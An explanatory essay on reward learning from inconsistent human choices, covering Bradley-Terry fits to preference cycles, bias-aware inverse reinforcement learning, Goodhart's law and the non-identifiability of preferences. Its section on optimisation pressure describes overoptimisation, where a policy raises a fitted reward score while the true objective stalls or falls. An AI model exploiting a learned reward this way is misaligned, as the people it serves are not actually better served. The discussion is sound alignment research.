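# Fitting one consistent reward function to an inconsistent agent, and how the fit fails outside typical situations

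## What it means to fit one objective to an inconsistent agent

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an objective from choices. It exists because people often find it easier to choose well than to write down what makes a choice good. An engineer collects examples of people choosing, finds the numerical objective that best accounts for them, and trains an AI system to score highly on that objective. ChatGPT was trained this way. But people, like some AI systems, are *inconsistent agents*, meaning that no fixed objective can fully explain their choices. The procedure still returns a *surrogate objective*, a single consistent reward or utility function fitted to reproduce the agent's observed choices. The surrogate may match the agent closely in *typical situations*, the ones the data came from, and still go wrong *off-distribution*, which means everywhere else.

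### A perfect fit to a cycle

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at a time. It picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time, but the data include only its choices for the first two pairs.

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. The agent chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C at the same rate. The natural logarithm of 70/30 is 0.847, so the fit places A 0.847 above B, and B 0.847 above C. This reproduces both observed rates exactly. But it also places A 1.695 above C, which predicts that the agent chooses A over C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

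More data on the same two pairs would not change this. Three options have three pairwise probabilities, but the model has only two free score gaps, and two observed pairs determine both. In general, $n$ options have $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities and $n-1$ gaps, as the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* notes (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The model would have fit any two percentages perfectly, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has a consistent ranking. The two gaps also determine the model's prediction for A against C. When A is favored over B and B over C, a Bradley-Terry model always makes A at least as likely to beat C as A is to beat B or B is to beat C, so here it must put A's chance against C at 70% or more.

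Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves an exact test for this problem. Scores that reproduce every observed choice rate exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For this agent the sum is three times 0.847, or 2.54, but the test can't be applied until the data include comparisons of C and A, which close the loop. If the data included all three pairs in equal numbers, the best fit would give the options identical scores and predict 50% for each pair. Those predictions would also be wrong, but the error would at least be visible.

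The problem is the circle of preferences, which the model cannot represent. The 70% figures alone would fit, because the model allows for noise, and an agent that chooses A over B most of the time and B the rest may simply be noisy.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

The example leaves out time, and most of the systems at issue act in sequence. The usual framework is the Markov decision process. An agent finds itself in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$, and moves to a new state with some probability. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its quality is its expected return:

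$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Reward learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour.

Running it backwards requires a *behavioural model*, meaning an assumed link from the agent's objective to its actions, mistakes included. If an analyst assumed flawless choice, a single slip by the agent would rule out its real objective. The common remedy is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ as, in the simplest case:

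$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ represents how rational the agent is. At $\beta=0$ the agent picks at random, and in the limit as $\beta \to \infty$ it always picks the best option. In between, it picks almost at random when the options are nearly equal and nearly always picks the best one when that option is much better, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes for sequences of actions.

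Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for an agent that settles for good enough, one whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice meet that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one with maximum entropy, so it adds as little as possible to the assumption. This justifies the formula reasonably well when one knows nothing about the agent's mistakes, but less well when the mistakes have a known direction, because the formula allows only errors that become rarer as more reward is at stake.

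With two options and $\beta$ absorbed into the scores, Boltzmann rationality becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In Zermelo's version, each option has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another option is its own strength divided by the sum of their strengths. In the opening example, the fitted strengths of A, B and C are 49, 21 and 9. A beats B in 49 cases out of 70, B beats C in 21 out of 30, and A should beat C in 49 out of 58.

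*Maximum-likelihood fitting* then selects the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. For $n$ comparisons, where a person in context $x_k$ chose $y_k^+$ and rejected $y_k^-$, the fitted reward is

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_k,y_k^+)-r(x_k,y_k^-)\big)$$

For a single pair with a 70% choice rate and a score gap $g$, the average log-likelihood is $0.7\log\sigma(g)+0.3\log\sigma(-g)$. Its slope is $0.7-\sigma(g)$, which is zero only when the predicted rate $\sigma(g)$ equals the observed rate. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant.

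What does the fit recover when no scores are right? The answer needs *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two agree. Its unit is the nat when calculated with natural logarithms. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood makes the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones as small as the model allows, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. In the cycle example, the divergence is zero for A against B and for B against C. For A against C it is 0.74 nats, which is large for a single yes-or-no choice, but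 the data never compare A with C, so that pair adds nothing to the average that the fit minimises.

### Reward models and inverse reinforcement learning

Two lines of work fit a reward function in this way, using different data. A *reward model* is a learned function, usually a neural network fitted to human comparisons, that scores an AI system's outputs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Existing models produced several responses to a prompt, a human labeller ranked them, and the engineers fitted a reward to the rankings. They then trained the language model to raise that reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as recordings of people driving, rather than from comparisons.

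Jeon and colleagues show that these are the same inference with different sets of options. A person comparing two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) chooses from a set of two. A person giving a demonstration chooses, implicitly, from every trajectory that they could have produced. With $\Xi$ for the set of all trajectories, the probabilities of the two kinds of data are

$$P(\xi_1)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\xi_D)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi\in\Xi}e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

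Only the length of the sum in the denominator differs. Zhu and colleagues use the correspondence to extend their guarantees from comparison-based reward fitting to a popular form of IRL, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Language models fit the framework too. In Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, and it has to come from human data.

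A comparison specifies the options, but with a demonstration the analyst has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Demonstrations also suffer badly from a lack of *identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But as Gleave and Toyer point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two rewards can also explain the same demonstrations and recommend different policies, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. They add that actively asking people for comparisons can avoid this ambiguity. That requires asking about the right pairs, which here would have included A and C.

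### How choices come to be inconsistent

An agent can depart from a single objective in several ways, and they cause different trouble for the fit.

*Cycles.* Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer takes the brighter of two applicants if their IQs differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Now line up three applicants, each 3 points brighter and somewhat less experienced than the one before. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, since those two are 6 points apart. Every step follows a sensible rule. (How often real people choose in circles is a matter of dispute: Tversky reported cycles in the laboratory, and *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) challenges the evidence.)

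A time-inconsistent person might prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. When day 30 comes, they switch and take the 100. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explains this with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. With delays of zero and one day, the discounted values are 100 and 55, so the person prefers the 100 dollars. With delays of 30 and 31 days, they are about 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the 110.

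*Framing effects.* Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When a second group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. Different students answered each version, so the study shows a reversal between groups, not within any one student. A reward model faces the same problem because it usually learns from the pooled judgements of many labellers. If its score depends only on the outcome, it cannot match both groups' preferences.

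*False beliefs.* A person walks across town to a noodle shop, not knowing that it has closed, and ends up eating somewhere else. This person's preferences may be perfectly consistent. They seem inconsistent only if an observer assumes the person knew the shop had closed. An analyst who makes that assumption will fit the wrong reward whether or not the preferences are consistent.

### Two ways of leaving typical situations

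A surrogate objective can end up being applied outside typical situations because the environment changes, or because someone optimises it harder in the same environment. Discussions often conflate these two causes, but they should be treated separately.

A new environment has different starting points, different options or different consequences for the same actions. The main reason to infer a reward is to cope with such changes. If the environment never changed, one could simply copy the demonstrator's actions, which is *imitation learning*. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) make this point in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and warn that the dynamics of some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one. Nobody can bound the resulting damage in general without knowing the new environment in advance.

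Harder optimisation can shift a policy towards outputs that the data rarely contained, even when the prompts stay the same. *Optimisation pressure* is how far a policy has moved from a reference policy to raise the fitted score, and researchers often measure it by the KL divergence between the two policies. In the three-option example, if the reference policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, a policy that produces them 62%, 27% and 11% of the time has moved 0.20 nats towards the fitted scores. A policy that always produces A has moved 1.10 nats, the maximum in this example.

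Has the movement achieved anything? Draw one option from the optimised policy and one from the reference policy, let the agent choose between them, and count identical draws as half a win. According to the fitted scores, always producing A should win 68% of these contests. It actually wins 50%. So would every other policy, because each option beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. The fitted score climbs and the agent is no better served. This is a mild case of *overoptimisation*, the regime in which the fitted score keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. (In real reward models it can fall, after rising at first.)

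The two departures expose errors in the fitted reward in different ways. A new environment may expose a flaw by chance, since usually nobody chose the environment for that purpose. An optimiser searches for outputs with high fitted scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the fitted reward overrates it. The second possibility matters more as the optimiser searches harder.

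### Goodhart's law

That observation is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once policymakers use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. Two of them require only selection on an imperfect measure, and these matter most for fitted rewards.

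In the *regressional* form, selecting on a proxy also selects for its error. Let the proxy $M$ equal the goal $G$ plus independent noise. Outputs with a very high $M$ tend to have both high $G$ and high noise. If $G$ and the noise are both standard normal, an output with $M = 4$ has an expected $G$ of 2, and one with $M = 6$ has an expected $G$ of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly benign in this simple case, because selecting harder still raises the expected true value even as the gap between $M$ and $G$ grows.

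In the *extremal* form, the relation between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. This can happen because the fitted model was too simple, though accurate enough where there was data. Suppose the true value of $x$ is $x-0.05x^2$ and the data cover values of $x$ from 0 to 2. A straight line with a slope of 0.9 matches the truth there to within 0.025, an error that few datasets would reveal. But the true value peaks at $x=10$ and falls back to zero at $x=20$, where the line gives about 18. It can also happen because the system itself behaves differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than its makers designed it for. Fitting a better curve within the normal range would not help with that.

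Regressional error is a reason to discount high scores, while extremal error can make pursuing them harmful. The mistake about A and C is extremal. The choice rates in that example contained no sampling error, and the fit failed because it extended a pattern to a pair where it does not hold.

### Three views of the surrogate

How worrying this is depends on what one takes a surrogate objective to be. On one view, people do have an objective and the fault lies in the behavioural model, so an analyst who describes their mistakes properly can recover what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model might predict the smoking very well and still miss what the person values. Sceptics reply that behaviour does not contain a single objective, so a richer account of mistakes only makes the surrogate more elaborate, not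 more accurate. A third, more practical view is that a surrogate can be useful without being true, as long as its user limits how strongly it is optimised. These views differ on questions that theory and experiment can address, including whether small errors in the behavioural model cause only small errors in the fitted reward, how much is lost when inconsistent choices are fitted to a single scale, and whether a fitted reward carries over to new environments and holds up under strong optimisation. They also differ on whether copying behaviour fails less than fitting an objective to it, and on whether utilities fitted to a language model's choices predict what the model does elsewhere.

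## The view that the objective can be recovered by modelling mistakes

A graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, not to lose sleep and submit late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show that an observer using Boltzmann rationality can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

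The argument for recovery is that people's wants explain much of what they do, and that their errors follow patterns that recur across tasks with different goals. An analyst who watches someone pursue many goals can therefore hope to learn the pattern and correct for it in each case. On this view, even a preference reversal reflects how a person plans, and their underlying wants may still be consistent.

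### Inferring wants and biases together

Evans and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They describe an agent that evaluates each action $a$ in state $s$ as though it lay $d$ steps in the future:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],\qquad C(a;s,d)\propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}$$

Here $U$ is the utility the analyst wants to recover, $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts, $C$ gives its choice probabilities, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. When the agent actually acts, $d$ is zero.

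Agents can differ in how they predict $a'$, the action they expect to take next. A *naive* agent assumes that its later self will weigh things as it does now, so it draws $a'$ from $C(s',d+1)$. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that its later self will treat that moment as the present, so it draws $a'$ from $C(s',0)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* agent, which sticks to its initial preferences, and proves that all three types behave optimally when discounting is exponential, so the choice between them matters only when preferences shift over time.

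The analyst places a prior over whole agents $\theta=(p(s),U,Y,k,\alpha)$, where $p(s)$ is the agent's belief about the world and $Y$ records whether it discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule then updates everything at once:

$$P(\theta\mid a_{0:T})\propto P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose someone sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A committed donut lover would have gone to another branch of the same shop, which was closer to the starting point. So either the walker chooses very noisily, or the walker is naive and gave in to temptation. Under the second explanation, the café's utility must be higher than the donut shop's, because the walker set out for the café, but not much higher, because the walker didn't resist the donuts.

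Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker preferred the café rated explanations of a new trip, and gave the highest ratings to those in which the walker was tempted or avoided temptation. In another, people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the people and the model, with false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, and 54% of the people agreed, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

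This is decent evidence that people explain choices by systematic error, but weaker evidence that the method recovers what anyone wants. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. The method was also judged throughout by whether it agreed with onlookers, since the walkers were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences to check against.

### A task left until the last day

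Procrastination is the clearest example of how a richer behavioural model can help. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which has utility −1, or waits, which has utility 0. The day after she works, she receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with delay. An analyst who knows the utilities of working and waiting wants to infer $R$. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

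The standard fit treats Alice as an optimal planner with Boltzmann noise. If $R$ is well above 1, working today beats waiting, because waiting leads at best to the same reward a little later. With two options, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks the better one at least half the time, however noisy it is. So if Alice cared about the paper, she would wait six days in a row with probability at most $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64. If she did not care, and her choices were not very noisy, she would almost certainly wait all six. By day six, the fit therefore assigns a very high probability to her not caring. When she does the work on day nine, only heavy noise can explain the whole record under this model, and the estimate of $R$ returns to roughly its starting value.

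Alice might instead be a naive hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$. If $R$ is 2.5 and we ignore the tiny penalty, working today is worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ to her. Working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3=0.33$, so she waits, expecting to work tomorrow. She repeats this calculation and waits each day until day nine, when she can't postpone the work any longer and does it because 0.25 is better than nothing. Any $R$ between 2 and 3 produces exactly this record. A fit that includes this possibility never assigns a high probability to Alice being indifferent, because someone who cares about the paper could easily have waited just as long.

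The example depends on the analyst knowing how burdensome the work is. A person with no bias may also put off a task, because today is busy and tomorrow might be easier. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study an analyst who sees only when people finish and does not know how the task's payoff varies from day to day. They prove that for any pattern in which the chance of finishing rises towards the deadline, and any degree of present bias, including none, some distribution of daily payoffs produces that pattern. The proof covers people who are fully naive or fully sophisticated about their bias. The timing alone therefore can't show that anyone is inconsistent.

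The practical errors can be large too. In one of their examples, the agent has no present bias, so the true factor applied to future payoffs is 1. Analysts who assume the wrong shape for the payoff distribution, but the right mean and variance, estimate that factor at between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that noisy data would hardly reveal the error. The estimate improves if the analyst also learns each day how much the agent would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In their example, 20 days of these answers are enough to estimate the bias precisely, but 5 are not.

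The main conclusion, that Alice wants the paper written, still holds if she was waiting for an easier day. But a reminder on day three would help her if she was procrastinating and annoy her if she had a sensible plan, and an observer can't tell which from the dates alone.

### Learning the bias from data

Analysts who can't say in advance which bias a person has may be able to learn it. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were optimal. Others were naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and every type came with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned the planner, which maps a grid and a reward to a policy. The researchers then adjusted the reward until the network reproduced the observed behaviour.

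Recovering the objective by modelling mistakes requires assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The researchers also either supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks or assumed that people plan nearly optimally, which they built in by first training the network on simulated optimal behaviour. Without either addition, the method obtained roughly none of the available reward, as expected from an impossibility theorem about separating reward from bias.

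Reward inference worked moderately well when some rewards were known or the agent was assumed to be near-optimal. Planning on the inferred reward obtained on average 89.5% of the maximum with known rewards and about 86% with the near-optimality assumption, compared with 79.7% when assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when assuming perfect optimality. The gain was largest for some noisy discounters. For the naive ones, learning from known rewards obtained 98.5%, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption.

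Those comparisons all used the same kind of network, however, and it was a poor planner. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planner obtained 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%, so using a learned planner lost as much as learning the bias gained on average. An exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality beat the learned one on noise-free naive discounters, 96% to 91%, but fell to 48% on noisy ones. In a 2020 podcast interview with Filan, Shah said learning the biases had helped only a little. Shah was also fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work, but thought better ways to infer what people want could still be useful as part of a larger plan.

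### What a known bias is worth

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much better inference could get if the bias were known exactly. They altered one part of an optimal planner at a time, such as its discounting or its beliefs about the results of actions, and measured how much probability exact Bayesian inference gave to the true reward. When the bias was known, the reward was often easier to infer than from a perfectly rational person. In small random environments, every type of bias they tried except one modelled on loss aversion had this effect at some strength.

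A rational person may act the same way under different goals. In one driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the merge revealed almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, so watching for the swerve effectively cut the candidates from four to two.

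In the same experiments, treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the analyst worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming noise. This is probably the most encouraging result for the recovery view, since nobody will measure a person's discount rate exactly. But all of these people were simulated, and the analyst's short list of possible biases always contained something close to the truth.

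An easier option is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate its noise level more accurately. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback by asking people to pursue a reward that the researchers already knew. Steering a robot through a task can be much harder than saying which of two routes is better, so using one value for both makes little sense.

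Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips once and picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. With $\beta=1$, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27%. With $\beta=10$, it gives about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. In simulations, fitting $\beta$ helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones, because their errors don't resemble undirected noise of any size. A user study with only seven participants found a benefit for demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made awkward.

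### Richer models since 2025

The results up to 2023 come mostly from toy worlds, and later work has removed some of their limits. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to map behaviour directly to rewards. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, this method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from weaknesses in the learned planner rather than from the problem itself.

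The method also worked for a simulated robot arm. When the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, and never picked anything up, the inferred reward still produced a policy that covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The method requires a large set of examples with known rewards, and a guarantee that people will behave after deployment as they did in training. Where the labelled states did not cover everything that a policy might explore, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

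Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model why errors happen. Their simulated driver attends to only some of the objects on the road, trading safety against mental effort, and may also have a habit such as ignoring ice. The method estimates the strength of such habits from the driving. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to recover than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car makes even a careless driver attend to it. So the biases with the most serious consequences can be the hardest to detect. The study also takes the driver's reward as given and infers only the bias, while recovering the objective would require inferring both.

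*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models by letting $\beta$ vary from one judgement to the next. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced the annotator's choice, and the reward model gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. The test used questions designed to elicit known biases and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained this way chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% under any fixed $\beta$ and 42.4% before training.

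This large effect depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for the four on which it did little better than guessing. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences. The risk looks small for a question about probability, which has a right answer. It is larger when someone prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one, because there is no standard besides that person's own judgement for calling the choice a mistake.

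Each of these studies uses information besides the behaviour to separate what the agent wants from its errors. Schwarzer and colleagues use a set of known rewards, Banerjee and colleagues use a known task, and Horter and colleagues use a judge with its own standard of good reasoning. This is not a problem when such information is available, as it often is, but the recent successes support only the narrower claim that modelling mistakes can recover the objective with this extra information.

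### Ninety-nine days of boring work

Supporters of this approach have pointed out that it has difficulty with long-term plans. For example, someone might study dull material for 99 days to pass an exam on day 100. A model on which this person enjoys dull material predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the exam could in principle predict all of them, but if small errors elsewhere make it miss on two days, it will score worse. An analyst who selects models by predictive accuracy will then choose the wrong account of what the person wants. If a shortcut to the qualification appears, the chosen model will wrongly predict that the person will carry on studying.

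Scoring models by likelihood helps a little. If the enjoyment model gives dull work a 99% chance every day, its total log loss over the 100 days is 5.6 nats, most of it from the last day. The exam model does better only if it gives the right action a probability above about 94.6% on a typical day, which is demanding for any model of a human being.

The natural reply is to collect finer-grained data. A person preparing for an exam studies the topics that will come up and goes back over the ones they got wrong. Suppose the records show which of ten chapters the person reads each day. The enjoyment model gives each chapter a 10% chance, while the exam model gives the right chapter a 50% chance. The exam model then gains $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats, over the enjoyment model each day. Over the 99 days it gains about 159 nats, so a few missed days hardly matter.

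I think this reply works for the exam, but it requires following one person for months, whereas most records cover many people briefly. A website that logs every page of revision may have no record of the exam. A model with the right mechanism also doesn't always predict best once its details are filled in. For years, language models that treated text as little more than a chain of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure, even though sentences do have that structure.

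More detailed data also can't distinguish between two accounts that predict the same behaviour. If the regretful smoker whom Evans and colleagues describe would turn down even a reliable cure, the smoker's behaviour is consistent with both a taste for smoking and an unwanted addiction. Friends can still tell the two apart from what they know about addiction and what the smoker says about it.

Shah made a related point to Filan about a person who wears a seat belt and eats too much cake. A system that assumed optimal behaviour could conclude that this person objects to dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of overeating, rather than that they are careless about dying. Each new detail in the data allows another distinction of this kind, and so another way to record a mistake as a preference.

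## The view that behaviour does not contain a single objective

Suppose someone eats salad at lunch and cake at midnight every day. A friend would say that this person wants to eat well but weakens when tired. An observer could also say that the person wants salad at lunch and cake at midnight and never makes a mistake, and both accounts predict every meal.

People who doubt that behaviour contains a single objective make two claims. One is that behaviour underdetermines the objective, so a person may have a definite objective that no record of their choices can reveal. The other is that an inconsistent person has no single objective. Better evidence, such as a detailed brain scan, could in principle identify the objective in the first case, but not in the second, where no single objective exists.

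### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's behaviour with a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer already knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would add no information.

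Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Ignoring ties and magnitudes, there are four possible reward functions, since either food may be better at either meal, and four possible policies for the two meals. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are $4^4=256$ planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. Watching the person eliminates three quarters of the pairs. But the remaining 256 include 64 for each reward function, so an observer who started out considering all planners equally likely has learned nothing about what the person wants.

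Some of the survivors are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The table compares them with the friend's account.

| Planner | Reward | What a system maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Rational at lunch, tempted at midnight | Salad is better at both meals | Salad, then salad |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person actually chooses, 0 for the alternative | Salad, then cake |
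| Fully anti-rational (always picks the worst option) | −1 for whatever the person actually chooses, 0 for the alternative | Cake, then salad |
| Indifferent (same meals whatever the reward) | 0 for everything | Anything |

The damage from choosing the wrong row can be large. *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return and the return that a policy actually gets. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals, which says that if any reward function might be the true one, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret:

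$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

If the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the highest possible regret over two meals is 4. A system that chooses each meal by coin toss has an expected regret of 2 whatever the person wants, and no strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Surprisingly, the paper argues that giving simpler explanations more weight does not solve the problem here, though it usually does for results of this kind. For example, a curve through a set of data points could take any values between them, but a smooth curve is normally the better guess.

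Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy in one short step, so the policy can't be much more complex than any pair that produces it. And anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. Writing $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner, this gives, for some modest constant $c$ and every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

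$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c\;\le\;K(p,R)+2c$$

The same goes for the fully rational and anti-rational pairs. So no account of the person, however sensible, can be much simpler than these three. (The constant depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language to make the sensible account very short, so the result is limited to languages without such tricks.)

Reversing the signs of both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$ also leaves behaviour unchanged, if $-p$ is defined as the planner that does with $R$ whatever $p$ does with $-R$. The program for $(-p,-R)$ needs only a couple more negations than the program for $(p,R)$. If a prior halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit of program, the prior probabilities of these two pairs differ by only a fixed factor, which may favour the wrong one. Observing more behaviour would never change that factor, because both pairs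 predict the same behaviour.

To conclude that Occam's razor picks the wrong account, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible account to be noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible account contains information about bias that the policy lacks. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to bias and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition also depends partly on who is judging, because people disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

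A critic can accept all of this and still reject the conjecture. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest program for it might combine wants with a flawed way of pursuing them. The degenerate accounts, which wrap the finished policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The sensible account could be the shortest even though it contains more information than the behaviour. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of the record of events, even though they also cover what would have happened under other conditions.

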